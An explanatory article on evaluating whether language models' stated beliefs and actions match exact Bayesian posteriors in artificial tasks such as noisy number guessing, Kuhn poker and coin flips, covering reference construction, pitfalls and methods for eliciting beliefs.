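# Testing whether a language model's beliefs and actions match an environment with known answers

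## What a known answer lets a tester check

Language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, are now used for work that requires inferring a lot from limited clues, such as advising on a diagnosis or ordering stock for a warehouse. A tester can study how well a model does this by placing it in a small artificial world, such as a guessing game or a card game, whose rules determine how probable each possibility is at each step. The tester can then calculate how likely each possibility is given the evidence, ask the model for its own estimates, and watch what it does next.

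### A secret number from 1 to 8

Suppose a computer picks a whole number from 1 to 8 with equal probability and hides it from the model. The number is the *hidden state*, the fact about the environment that the model cannot see and must infer. Before the model gets any evidence, each number has probability 1/8, and this distribution is the *prior*. The model asks whether the number is above 4, and the computer truthfully answers yes. That leaves 5, 6, 7 and 8, each with probability 1/4. A general rule gives the same result and also works when the answer is less obvious.

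The rule needs one more ingredient, the *likelihood*: how probable the evidence would be if a given hidden state were the true one. If the secret number is 6, a "yes" is certain, so the likelihood is 1. If it is 3, a "yes" is impossible and the likelihood is 0. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every state, then divides by the total so that the results sum to 1:

P(state | evidence) = P(evidence | state) × P(state) ÷ (the sum of that product over all states)

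For the number 6 this gives (1 × 1/8) ÷ (4 × 1/8) = 1/4, and for the number 3 it gives 0. The resulting distribution is the *posterior*. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) explains that the posterior after one observation serves as the prior for the next, provided that the observations are independent given the hidden state. If the model then asks "is it even?" and the answer is yes, 6 and 8 each have probability 1/2. In a noisy version of the game, where the computer sometimes answers falsely, the likelihoods lie between 0 and 1, so no number is ruled out and the arithmetic is longer.

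The tester computes the posterior and keeps it as the *reference posterior*. When the tester asks how likely each number is, the model replies with eight probabilities, its *stated belief*. Suppose that after the first answer the model may also name one number, and earns a point if it is right. Under the reference posterior, guessing 5, 6, 7 or 8 has an expected payoff of 1/4 of a point and guessing a lower number has an expected payoff of zero. Each of the four higher numbers is therefore a *best response*, which is an action with the highest expected payoff under a given belief. Because a best response depends on the belief, a model that puts 0.7 on the number 3 makes a best response to its own belief by naming 3, however badly that belief fits the evidence.

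### Five questions inside one win rate

Suppose the game ends after one answer and one guess, and count only the games in which the answer was yes. A model that spreads its belief evenly over 5 to 8 and guesses 5 wins a quarter of them. A model that reports certainty in 7 and guesses 7 also wins a quarter, even though the even spread is exactly right and the certainty is baseless. The error does harm only if the game continues. If the answer to "is it odd?" is no, the model that was certain of 7 has zero probability on every remaining number, and Bayes' rule cannot raise any of those probabilities above zero because it only multiplies and rescales. More generally, Filbry and colleagues argue that a model that puts all its belief on one hypothesis after a single experiment may beat an ideal reasoner on one run, but does worse on average because it will sometimes have ruled out the true hypothesis.

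A win rate combines at least five things that a tester can check separately: whether the model's probabilities agree with each other, whether they match the posterior, whether the action follows from those probabilities, whether the action succeeded, and whether repeated runs agree. The table below gives the results for six imaginary players who have all heard "yes" when the secret number is 7.

| Stated belief | Guess | Coherent? | Matches the posterior? | Guess follows from belief? | Wins? | Same guess every run? |
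|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 on each of 5–8 | always 5 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| certain of 7 | always 7 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1/4 on each of 5–8 | always 3 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| 1/8 on each of 1–8 | always 3 | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 1/4 on each of 5–8 | 5–8 at random | yes | yes | yes | one run in four | no |
| 1/4 on each of 5–8, but 0.7 for "odd" | always 7 | no | yes, on the eight numbers | yes | yes | yes |

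A model is *coherent* if its probabilities are consistent with each other under the rules of probability, and a tester can check this without knowing the posterior. The standard argument for coherence uses bets. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to "the number is even" and 0.5 to "the number is odd". If it will buy bets at those prices, someone can sell it a bet on each statement that pays 1 if the statement is true. The model pays 1.1 and collects 1 whatever the number is. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books in forecasting questions about future events. When each question went into a separate conversation, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared one conversation, the failure rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario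 in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

A player can have coherent beliefs and still ignore the evidence, for example by keeping 1/8 on every number after hearing "yes." A tester therefore has to check the belief itself as well as *belief-action consistency*, the extent to which actions are best responses to the model's own belief. If the player believes every number is equally likely, every guess has the same expected payoff, so every guess counts as consistent, even 3, which can't be right.

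Success depends partly on luck, even for a perfect reasoner. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, therefore score each recommendation in two ways. In their task, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user whose preferences it has to learn from earlier choices. A recommendation is "Bayes correct" if it matches that of an ideal Bayesian assistant and "Oracle correct" if it matches what the user really wanted. Even the ideal assistant is not always Oracle correct. They also point out that many different beliefs lead to the same choice, so a tester cannot infer the assistant's belief from a right choice.

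*Run-to-run agreement* is how often repeated runs on the same input give the same output. The player who always says 3 has perfect agreement. The player who picks at random from 5 to 8 makes a best response every time, but any two of its runs agree with probability only 1/4. An instruction can therefore raise agreement while leaving the model as wrong as before, or making it worse.

Real models also show this gap between a right answer and a right belief. Filbry and colleagues gave models an invented world of protein classes, along with every probability needed to work out which class a sample belonged to. With reasoning switched off, so that they had to answer at once, the more recent open models in the test often picked the most likely protein but gave it far too much or too little probability. With reasoning switched on, Gemma 4 31B came close to the exact posterior and performed as well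 as the Bayesian reference. The gap therefore doesn't appear in every model and setting.

A correct belief does not guarantee good action. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had four models manage an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks, with hidden problems such as port congestion or a failing supplier, and required a written explanation with every order. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each named 84–88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week of onset. Their skill scores ranged from 0.62 down to −0.23, on a scale where 0 is a simple reordering rule that ignores all symptoms and 1 is a Bayesian reference that gets no observations beyond the model's. Two of the four did worse than the simple rule. The reference used the exact probabilities that govern the simulated world, while the models had a description in words, which may account for some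 of their distance from 1. This difference does not readily explain the spread among the models, since all four read the same description.

In *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), Kingston, Singh and Blair scored language models' stated beliefs and actions at every decision in five small games, including simplified forms of poker. They observe that the two "can fail independently", and the three open models they tested, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, did poorly on both. On average, the models would have had to move 25–29% of their probability to match the posterior computed for an opponent playing a near-equilibrium strategy. Their actions were best responses to their own stated beliefs 39–53% of the time, compared with 36–38% for random play. These were small models without a reasoning mode, so the figures don't show how the largest systems of 2026 would perform.

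### Why an answer key is not enough

Most tests of language models are lists of questions with an answer key. A tester can use such a list to measure how often the model is right and how often its runs agree, and can add a few questions to check whether its probabilities are coherent. The key does not contain the right degree of belief. If a model gives 70% to Canberra as the capital of Australia, the key shows that Canberra is correct, but a tester can't judge whether 70% was the right response to the evidence in the model's training, because nobody can write down what that evidence was. In the number game, the tester chose the prior and knows the single piece of evidence, so the tester can calculate that the right probability after the "yes" is 1/4 and that 1/8 and 1 are both wrong.

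The usual remedy is to check *calibration*, for example by collecting everything the model called 70% likely and seeing whether about 70% of it was true. This is worth doing, but a model can be perfectly calibrated without learning anything from the evidence. Suppose a player assigns 1/8 to each of the eight numbers in every game, whatever the evidence. Exactly one of the eight is correct in each game, so its 1/8 claims come true exactly one time in eight. To detect that the player ignores the evidence, a tester has to compare its probabilities with the posterior for each particular game.

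Tsvilodub and colleagues give some evidence that the difference also matters in training. They compared two versions of a small model, Gemma 2 9B, which earlier researchers had trained on the flight task by the same procedure. One was trained on the users' true choices, the answer key, and the other on the ideal assistant's recommendations, some of which were wrong about the user. The first agreed with the ideal assistant in 69% of cases and the second in 84%, where chance would give a third. The ideal assistant is wrong only when the evidence it has supports the wrong answer, and the true choices alone don't show which mistakes were reasonable.

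An ordinary question set also attaches no payoffs to its answers, so a tester has no best response to compare an action with. A tester can add a decision to each question, as Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did with medical diagnosis in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They distinguish the true posterior, the belief the agent acts on, and the belief it reports. An agent may act on a very inaccurate belief, and it may also report an accurate probability that it does not use in its decisions. A tester cannot tell which of these has happened by scoring the report against outcomes.

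### What "belief" means here

On the most modest reading, a belief is an output. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring how far models bend to their users' views, defines a model's beliefs as the probability estimates it gives on request, without assuming that these match any internal state. Kingston and colleagues also treat beliefs as outputs. They asked the same system for an action in one call and a belief in another, which did not include the action, and compared the two. A conflict between the outputs is a fact about the system's behaviour, but it does not show that the model acted against its beliefs, since the action may have followed from a belief the model never stated.

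Yamin and colleagues set two further conditions for treating a stated belief as an account of why an agent acts. The belief should contain everything the agent knows that bears on the decision, and the agent's choices should change when the belief does. In the number game, a model would fail the first condition if it stated a probability of 1/8 for every number after every answer, yet always guessed above 4 after hearing "yes" and below 5 after hearing "no". Its guesses would reflect information missing from its stated belief, so that belief could not fully explain them. The researchers found that choices in the diagnostic tasks also reflected information missing from the stated beliefs, though the discrepancies were small for the strongest models.

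Game theorists use "belief" in a more exact sense. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) defines beliefs as distributions over a game's hidden variables that are sufficient for choosing well. In the number game, the posterior is sufficient, so a player who has it can forget which questions led to it. For example, the best guesses are the same after any history that leaves a probability of 1/4 on each number from 5 to 8. Sobotka and colleagues look for this information in the activations the model computes on the way to an answer, and they stress that finding it there does not show that the model uses it. They worked with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, and estimated that acting optimally on the decoded information would have improved payoffs in about 95% of games.

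Philosophers raise a more basic doubt about whether a language model has beliefs at all. Sceptics argue that a model only predicts which words follow which, so nothing in it is about numbers or flights. The usual reply is that a system that predicts text may do better if it keeps track of what is true, just as an investor who cares only about returns may still need accurate beliefs about companies. Whether a given model keeps track of what is true is an empirical question. Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of whether models lie, grant that attributing beliefs to models remains controversial. In support of doing so, they cite a model trained on the board game Othello that maintains an internal representation of the board, and they report that larger models more often give consistent answers to related questions.

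Agreement alone would not convince everyone that a model has beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for calling something inside a model a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity (the same form of representation across subjects) and use in guiding what the model does. They argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough by itself, partly because many structures that are not beliefs would pass a coherence check. They also note that many accounts of belief require no internal representation.

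On one such account, a system has a belief if supposing so predicts its behaviour well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models up to 500 cases in each of three fields (kidney-disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf and the results of social-science experiments) and made 16 differently worded requests about each case, some for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then checked whether one number inferred for each case, read as a degree of belief, could predict held-back responses. For the most capable models, it ranked those responses correctly in roughly 80–95% of comparisons, and for weaker models it did much less well. On this account, then, having beliefs is a matter of degree and increases with capability.

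Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all of their results and still deny that the models believe anything. The dispute affects how a tester can describe a failure. If a model outputs a probability of 1/4 for each number from 5 to 8 and then guesses 3, the sceptic can agree that the two outputs are inconsistent and that the guess gave up a chance to score a point, but would not accept that the model knew 3 was a bad guess.

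## Building a task whose correct beliefs can be computed

The number game with truthful answers is too easy to be a good test of a model's beliefs, because a player can find the posterior by crossing numbers off and splitting the probability equally among the rest. In the noisy version, the player has to weigh the answers against each other.

### The noisy guessing game

The computer again picks a whole number from 1 to 8 with equal probability. This time, it independently answers each yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 0.8 and falsely with probability 0.2. The prompt gives the model all these rules.

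Suppose the model asks "is it above 4?" and the computer answers yes. That answer has a likelihood of 0.8 if the number is from 5 to 8, because it is then true, and 0.2 if the number is from 1 to 4, because it is then false. Multiplying by the prior of 1/8 gives 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1 for each high number and 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.025 for each low one. The eight products add up to 4 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.025 = 0.5. Dividing each product by that total gives a probability of 0.20 for each number from 5 to 8 and 0.05 for each number from 1 to 4.

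The model then asks "is it above 6?" and the computer answers no. That answer is true for the numbers 1 to 6 and false for 7 and 8. The posterior from the first answer now serves as the prior:

| Number | Probability before this answer | Likelihood of "no" | Product | Product ÷ 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each of 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 1/14 (about 0.071) |
| each of 5, 6 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 2/7 (about 0.286) |
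| each of 7, 8 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 1/14 (about 0.071) |

The divisor is the sum of the products over all eight numbers, 4 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.56.

The tester can check the code with a shortcut that gives the same result. A true answer is four times as likely as a false one, so each answer that conflicts with a number divides that number's weight by 4. The numbers 5 and 6 fit both answers, while each of the other six conflicts with exactly one. The relative weights are therefore 4 each for 5 and 6, and 1 for each of the others. These add up to 14, so 5 and 6 each have a probability of 4/14, or 2/7.

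The computer makes a new random draw for every answer, so repeating a question gives the model more evidence. Suppose the model asks "is it above 4?" twice and gets yes both times. With separate draws, each high number is now 16 times as likely as each low one and has a probability of 4/17, or about 0.235. If the computer instead drew once per question and repeated that answer, the second yes would add no information and each high number would stay at 0.20. If the prompt leaves out this rule, the tester can't say which belief is right.

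### Where the reference posterior comes from

The calculation above lists every hidden state and applies Bayes' rule to each one. Listing the states is the best method when a computer can go through them all, because the result is exact and easy to check. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) used this method for a film recommender. Each user belongs to one of four types, and the tester knows how likely each type is to give each film each possible star rating. After every rating, the program uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the user belongs to each type. It can also predict the user's rating of a new film by averaging the predictions for the four types, weighted by each type's probability.

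Listing fails when there are infinitely many hidden states, as with a coin whose chance of heads could be anything between 0 and 1. Here a formula does the work. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the posterior belongs to a well-known family, the beta distributions, and the probability that the next flip lands heads is

(1 + number of heads) ÷ (2 + number of flips)

Three heads in four flips give 4/6, or about 0.67. Samanta and colleagues used this formula for sequences of 100 flips. But the probability for the next flip reveals only part of the posterior. One head in two flips and 50 heads in 100 both give 1/2, although the longer sequence leaves far less uncertainty about the coin's bias.

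Many worlds have no such formula. Suppose the evidence is a laboratory measurement that depends on several hidden properties of a sample, and that these properties vary within each class. To find the likelihood of a measurement given a class, the tester would have to average over every combination of properties. A program can instead generate thousands of simulated samples from the class and average over those. Filbry and colleagues used this method, called Monte Carlo simulation, for the harder version of their protein world.

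A simulated posterior has some error. If the true likelihood is 0.2 and the program counts how many of 10,000 simulated cases match the evidence, its estimate will typically be off by about 0.004. An error that small is harmless, but evidence that appears once in 10,000 cases would need far more simulated cases. One safeguard is to run the simulation twice with different random numbers and confirm that the two posteriors are much closer to each other than either is to the model's belief.

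Card games raise another difficulty, because the likelihood depends on how the opponent plays. Kuhn poker is played with a jack, a queen and a king. Each of the two players gets one card, and the third stays face down. If the model holds the queen, its opponent has the jack or the king with probability 1/2 each. If the opponent then opens with a bet, the model should update these probabilities according to how often this opponent bets with each card.

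A tester can fill that gap by assuming that the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy. In an equilibrium, neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium solver approximates one by playing through the game repeatedly and shifting probability towards the actions that would have done better. In any equilibrium of Kuhn poker that includes opening bets, a player makes them three times as often with a king as with a jack, so the model should give the king a probability of 3/4. If the opponent instead bets on every hand, the bet carries no information and the right probability is still 1/2.

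Kingston and colleagues computed posteriors of this kind for their five games. Their solver was so accurate that even a perfect counter-strategy could gain at most 0.013% of the largest payoff against its play. But the posteriors were exact for only one of the four opponents the models faced, the one that played the solver's strategy. An equilibrium player never makes certain moves. If the opponent makes one anyway, every hidden state has a likelihood of zero, so Bayes' rule would divide by zero. The researchers handled such positions by mixing a small amount of random play into the assumed strategy.

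### A reference built from the model's own answers

In all of these methods, the tester sets the likelihoods. But in open-ended Twenty Questions, where the secret can be any animal and the player may ask anything, nobody has a table of how probable a "yes" is for every animal and question. Filbry and colleagues therefore took the likelihoods from the model. They asked it how compatible each animal on a list of candidates was with each answer, applied Bayes' rule to those numbers, and compared the result with the belief the model gave when it considered all the answers together.

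Suppose only a penguin and an ostrich remain, with equal probability, and the answer to "does it swim?" is yes. A model that gives this answer a likelihood of 0.9 for the penguin and 0.3 for the ostrich should assign the penguin a probability of 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. A model that swaps the two likelihoods should assign 0.75 to the ostrich, and it gets a perfect score if it does. A reference computed from the model's own likelihoods therefore tests whether its beliefs are consistent with its view of the evidence, not whether they are true.

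Another limit is that the reference covers only the animals on the model's list of candidates. Filbry and colleagues had the model revise this list once per turn, since it can't assign a probability to every animal that exists. If the secret animal is a pangolin and the model never lists it, the pangolin has zero probability in both the model's stated beliefs and the reference, so the comparison shows no error.

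### What to tell the model

If the prompt states the prior and the noise rate, a wrong belief points to a mistake in using them. Without them, the model has to supply its own, and the tester no longer knows which posterior it should reach. For example, a model that assumes every answer is true will put 1/4 on each number from 5 to 8 after the first "yes", and nothing in the prompt would contradict that assumption.

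A tester who wants the model to work out the noise rate can still keep an exact reference by giving a prior for the noise too. For example, the prompt might say that the computer is equally likely to answer truthfully always or with probability 0.6. The hidden state is now a number and a reliability, so the program lists 16 combinations instead of eight. After the same two answers as before, 5 and 6 each have a probability of about 0.327, compared with 0.286 in the original game, and the other six numbers have about 0.058 each. The average reliability is 0.8 in both games, but here, if the number is 5 or 6, both answers were true, which makes it more likely that the computer always tells the truth. A reference that used 0.8 at every step would be wrong from the second answer on.

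The reference should also have the same information as the model. In the film recommender, the program knew the full distribution of each type's ratings for each film, while the prompt gave the models only the averages. If one type always gives a film three stars and another gives it one or five with equal probability, both average three. The program can then tell from a five-star rating which of the two types the user is, but a model that has only the averages can't. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge this difference, treat their reference as an upper bound and expect even a good reasoner to fall somewhat short of it.

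Memory can distort a test in the opposite direction, by giving the model information that the reference lacks. A model that has read thousands of film reviews may know who tends to like a given film without looking at the ratings in the prompt. Samanta and colleagues therefore replaced titles and genres with anonymous labels, and Filbry and colleagues invented the terms in their protein world. These changes make the tests less realistic. A model that does well with made-up labels may still do badly when its background knowledge conflicts with the evidence, so someone testing medical advice, for example, will eventually need a version with real diseases.

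### Secrets, noise and number of turns

A player who is always certain of 7 looks perfect if the secret is always 7. If each number is the secret equally often, this player assigns the truth an average probability of only 1/8, the same as a player who never updates. Filbry and colleagues made each of the eight classes the hidden state once in each of their five protein worlds, which gave 40 runs. A tester who rotates secrets like this should start a new conversation for each game. Otherwise the model could rule out secrets that had already come up, and the uniform prior would no longer be correct.

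The tester should draw secrets from the same prior that the reference uses. The coin formula treats every bias as equally likely, but the coins in *BayesBench* had biases of only 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. After a single head, the formula gives a probability of about 0.67 for another head, while someone who knew that those three biases were the only options, and equally likely, would say about 0.58. The difference almost vanishes over 100 flips, so it matters most in the early turns.

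The noise level determines how hard the task is. If the computer's answers are true half the time, they carry no information and the posterior stays at 1/8. If they are always true, the player can again just cross numbers off. At noise levels in between, the tester has to decide how many turns to allow.

A player who gets truthful answers can find one number among eight in three questions by halving the possibilities each time. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), a collection of training environments for language models, includes a game in which the player guesses a secret number from 1 to 50 and hears whether it is higher or lower than each guess. *GEM* gives the best achievable number of turns as about 5.6, the number of times 50 must be halved to reach 1.

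Noise makes the search much longer. Suppose the player asks "is it above 4?", "is it 3, 4, 7 or 8?" and "is it even?". Any three answers fit exactly one number, but with a truth rate of 0.8 that number's probability is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. A player who repeats each question until one answer has come up four more times than the other needs about 20 questions on average, after which one number has a probability of about 0.99.

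The middle turns are the most useful for testing beliefs. A player who ignores the evidence is still close to the posterior at the start, and one who jumped to the right number on a hunch is close to it by the end. Scoring every turn, not only the last, includes the middle turns, where these players differ from one who weighs the evidence properly.

### Why a program should hold the secret

A short program can run each game. It draws the secret number, generates each true or false answer, records the conversation and updates the reference posterior, and it never puts the number in the text that the model reads. *GEM* uses a common pattern for such programs, in which one command starts a new game and another takes the player's move and returns the reply, the score and whether the game is over.

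In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a second language model, usually GPT-4o-mini, to run Twenty Questions, because its answers require general knowledge. They found programs more reliable for games with fixed rules, such as Mastermind and Battleship. They also added a judge, either a program or another language model, to remove failed games that had wrongly counted as successes.

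A deeper problem is that the model may not be holding any particular secret. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a model ten numbers drawn from 0 to 99, told it to choose one silently, and had another model ask yes-or-no questions about it. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which number it had chosen, so that the question could not influence later answers in the main game. Their *drift rate* is the number of times the reported choice changed, divided by the number of turns. They repeated the test with ten named things, such as a panda and the Eiffel Tower.

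| Model | Numbers | Numbers, with reasoning | Named things | Named things, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | not tested | 23% | not tested |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 29% | 11% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 54% | 38% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 71% | 12% | 33% |

Nearly every conversation contained at least one change. Random sampling does not explain the results for the versions without reasoning, because the researchers set the secret-holder's temperature, which controls randomness in its output, to zero. They could not do this for some of the reasoning versions, so chance may account for part of their drift. All of these models date from 2024 and 2025.

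The model's answers often don't reveal these changes. If the secret is even and both 12 and 62 are on the list, a model can switch from one to the other without contradicting itself. In the number game, a checker found no contradictions in GPT-4o's answers, although the model's choice changed in 43% of turns. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) includes a version of Twenty Questions in which the model holds the secret and loses as soon as its answers contradict each other. A model that kept switching words would still win that game if each word fit all its answers.

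Training can also reduce drift without making the answers right. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to keep its reported choice close to its first one. The drift rate fell from 37% to 14%, but the checker still found contradictions in every conversation.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove why this happens in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. Suppose a model has answered "yes" to "is it above 4?" and nothing else. Its secret might be 5 or 8. The next question is "is it above 6?", which requires a "no" if the secret is 5 and a "yes" if it is 8. But the model's reply depends only on the visible conversation, which is the same in both cases, so the probability of a "yes" must be the same too. The model therefore can't answer correctly for every secret it might have chosen. The proof doesn't rule out consistent answers from a model that always chooses the first item in the list, because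 it could recompute that choice each turn. The drift rates suggest that the models Luo and colleagues tested did not do this.

Hidden reasoning doesn't solve the problem if the system discards it between turns. Baldelli and colleagues report that standard chat interfaces do this. They tested four open models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families on Hangman and on a game in which the model plays a patient with a secret illness. After four turns, they split the conversation into copies. In one copy they asked for the secret, and in the others they asked about five candidates that fitted everything said so far. Without private notes, the models confirmed the secret they had revealed and no other candidate in 2–26% of games. With a private note that the system rewrote every turn and added to the next prompt, they did so in 76–100% of Hangman games. In the illness game with such a note, GPT-OSS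 120B did so 96% of the time, but Qwen3 32B, which often gave its secret away, did so only 18% of the time.

Luo and colleagues likewise state that the target shifts unless the model has it in context, though they give no separate figures for that condition. *Lying to Win* (2026), a study of deception, keeps the target in context by having the model write down its selected object every turn.

The reference posterior used to score the guesser assumes that one fact produced all the answers, so it is unreliable if the secret changes between answers. If the secret was 5 when the model answered the first question and 8 when it answered the second, a guesser that followed Bayes' rule perfectly could still become confident in a number that was never the secret.

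### When the reference is wrong

Even when the secret is fixed and the arithmetic is correct, a tester can score good reasoning as a mistake if the reference assumes a strategy the opponent isn't using. Suppose a model has watched its opponent in Kuhn poker bet on every hand. It holds the queen, sees another bet and keeps its probability for the king at 1/2. That is the right belief about this opponent, but the equilibrium posterior is 3/4, so the tester records an error of 1/4. If the model holds the jack, the recorded error is 1/2, because an equilibrium player never opens with a bet on the queen. The reference probability for the king is therefore 1, while the correct probability is again 1/2.

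Kingston and colleagues acknowledge this fault. They reduced it by telling the models to assume an unexploitable opponent when stating a belief. In the main experiment, the models also had no record of earlier hands, so they couldn't learn how an opponent really played. When the researchers supplied such a record, the average distance from the equilibrium posterior rose from 25–29% to 30–36%. The models may have reasoned worse with a longer prompt, or they may have begun to read their weaker opponents correctly. Comparing their beliefs with the equilibrium posterior can't distinguish these explanations. A tester who programs the opponent knows how it plays and can also compute a posterior for that opponent.

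A reasonable difference in priors can look like irrationality in the same way. Most real coins are close to fair, and someone might expect this about as firmly as if they had already seen nine heads and nine tails. After eight heads in ten flips, they would estimate the chance of another head as 18/30, or 0.6, while someone with a uniform prior would estimate 9/12, or 0.75. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. After 800 heads in 1,000 flips, their estimates differ by less than 0.01, so an error that shrinks as evidence accumulates may come from the prior, while one that persists probably has another cause.

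In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) conclude that priors are the main source of error in coin-flip tasks and that the models' updates are broadly sound. Samanta and colleagues' results suggest that priors don't explain all of the error. Their smaller models stayed too close to 1/2, as they would if they strongly expected fair coins. The larger ones, up to 70 billion parameters, often moved too far towards 0 or 1. An expectation of fair coins can't produce that, because it always pulls the estimate back towards 1/2. The prompt's wording may have contributed. It was a request to predict the next flip, and the best single prediction for a coin that favours heads is always heads.

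Stating the prior in the prompt helps, but the model may not adopt it. Gupta and colleagues found that the flips a model sees outweigh the coin bias stated in its instructions. A tester can check by asking for the model's belief before giving it any evidence. If the model doesn't assign 1/8 to each number, the tester can compute a second posterior from the probabilities it reported. If the model's later belief matches only this second posterior, the model started from a different prior. A belief that matches neither posterior suggests a fault in the updating.

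## Getting the model to state its belief

In the noisy guessing game, after a "yes" to "is it above 4?" and a "no" to "is it above 6?", the tester knows that 5 and 6 each have a probability of 2/7 and that each of the other six numbers has a probability of 1/14. To compare the model's belief with this posterior, the tester needs the model's own probability for each of the eight numbers. The table lists four ways to get these probabilities, which can give different results for the same model at the same point in the game.

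| Method | What the tester learns | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for written probabilities | what the model reports on request | one call and a reply that a program can read |
| Read the probabilities of answer tokens | how likely the model is to give each answer | one call, a short answer and access to the model's token probabilities |
| Ask for one answer many times and count | how often the model gives each answer | dozens or thousands of calls |
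| Train a classifier on activations | what a simple formula can recover from inside the model | open weights and thousands of games with known secrets |

### Asking for numbers

The most direct method is to give the model the rules and the evidence and ask for its probabilities. In the number game, the prompt could read:

> A computer has picked a whole number from 1 to 8, each with equal probability. It answers every yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 0.8 and falsely with probability 0.2, independently each time. You asked "is it above 4?" and it answered yes. You asked "is it above 6?" and it answered no. How probable is each number from 1 to 8? Reply with eight decimals between 0 and 1, in order, that add up to 1. Write nothing else.

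Filbry and colleagues used a similar request in their protein world. If a reply didn't fit the format, they tried up to twice more. Phi-4, an older open model, broke the format so often that they started its reply with the name of the first protein class. Sobotka and colleagues found that models sometimes wrote fractions such as 4/6, which a program expecting decimals would reject. Models may give unreadable replies more often in hard positions, so a tester who discards these replies should report how many there were.

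The probabilities in a readable reply may still not add up to 1. Suppose the model gives 0.3 to each of 5 and 6 and 0.1 to each of the other six numbers, a total of 1.2. To *normalise* the reply, the tester divides each probability by that total, which gives 0.25 for 5 and 6 and about 0.083 for the rest. Before this step, the model seems to overrate all eight numbers. Afterwards, the model clearly has too little confidence in 5 and 6, because it treats them as three times as likely as the others when the evidence makes them four times as likely. Normalising also hides the incoherence of the original probabilities, so the tester should keep their total too.

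Some testers ask about one possibility at a time. In Twenty Questions, Filbry and colleagues asked whether each candidate animal fitted all the answers so far, which is a question about likelihoods, then normalised the results across the candidates. In the number game, the two answers have a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the number is 5 or 6 and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 if it is any other. These likelihoods add up to 2.24 across the eight numbers, so normalising gives 5 and 6 the correct probability of 0.64 ÷ 2.24 = 2/7 each. Normalising the likelihoods works here only because every number was equally likely at the start. With any other prior, the tester would have to multiply each likelihood by the number's prior probability first.

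A model can also express its belief in words such as "likely" or "almost certain". The tester has to convert each word to a number, and people disagree about which number each word stands for. If the model outputs "likely" when the posterior is 0.6, the tester can't tell whether an apparent error comes from the model's belief or from the conversion. Words are more useful for studying how users would interpret the model's answers.

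### Token probabilities and repeated answers

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before producing each one, it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt asks for a single number with no explanation, the tester can look up the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "8" and normalise them so that they sum to 1, since other tokens, such as "The", will have received a little of the probability.

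The model's token probabilities are its probabilities of saying each number, which can differ from its degree of belief in that number. If asked which number is most likely, a perfect reasoner would always say 5 or 6, so its token probabilities for those two numbers would add up to 1, although their posterior probabilities add up to only 4/7. Sobotka and colleagues asked a question of this kind about poker when they asked which card an opponent was most likely to hold. Such a question is fine if the tester only checks whether the top answer is right. But a tester who treats all the token probabilities as a belief assumes that the model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its confidence in it.

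Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of the two kinds of evidence in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* They compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions about uncertain events with the probabilities the models gave to different completions of a text. The models often chose the correct answer, but their completion probabilities showed systematic biases and often failed to change properly with new evidence. The study predates most reasoning models. Its results could also have arisen because completion probabilities depend partly on what people tend to write, and people may write about surprising outcomes more often than they happen.

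Reasoning makes token probabilities harder to interpret. A model that has just written "so the best answer is 5" will give the token "5" a probability close to 1, however uncertain its reasoning was. In Twenty Questions, Filbry and colleagues used token probabilities for models without reasoning and written probabilities for models with it. The models' beliefs were much more consistent with reasoning on, but the change in elicitation method may account for part of the improvement. It can't account for all the benefits of reasoning they found, because reasoning also helped greatly in the protein world, where they asked for written probabilities both with and without reasoning.

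A tester who can't see the token probabilities can instead ask for one number in many separate conversations and count the answers. At temperature 0, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the counts suggest certainty whatever the model believes. At temperature 1, the system draws each token with the probability that the model computed, so for a one-token answer without reasoning, the counts approach the token probabilities and have the same drawback. They are also imprecise. If the model says "5" with probability 2/7, the share of fives in 50 answers will typically be off by about 0.06, and reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 2,000 answers.

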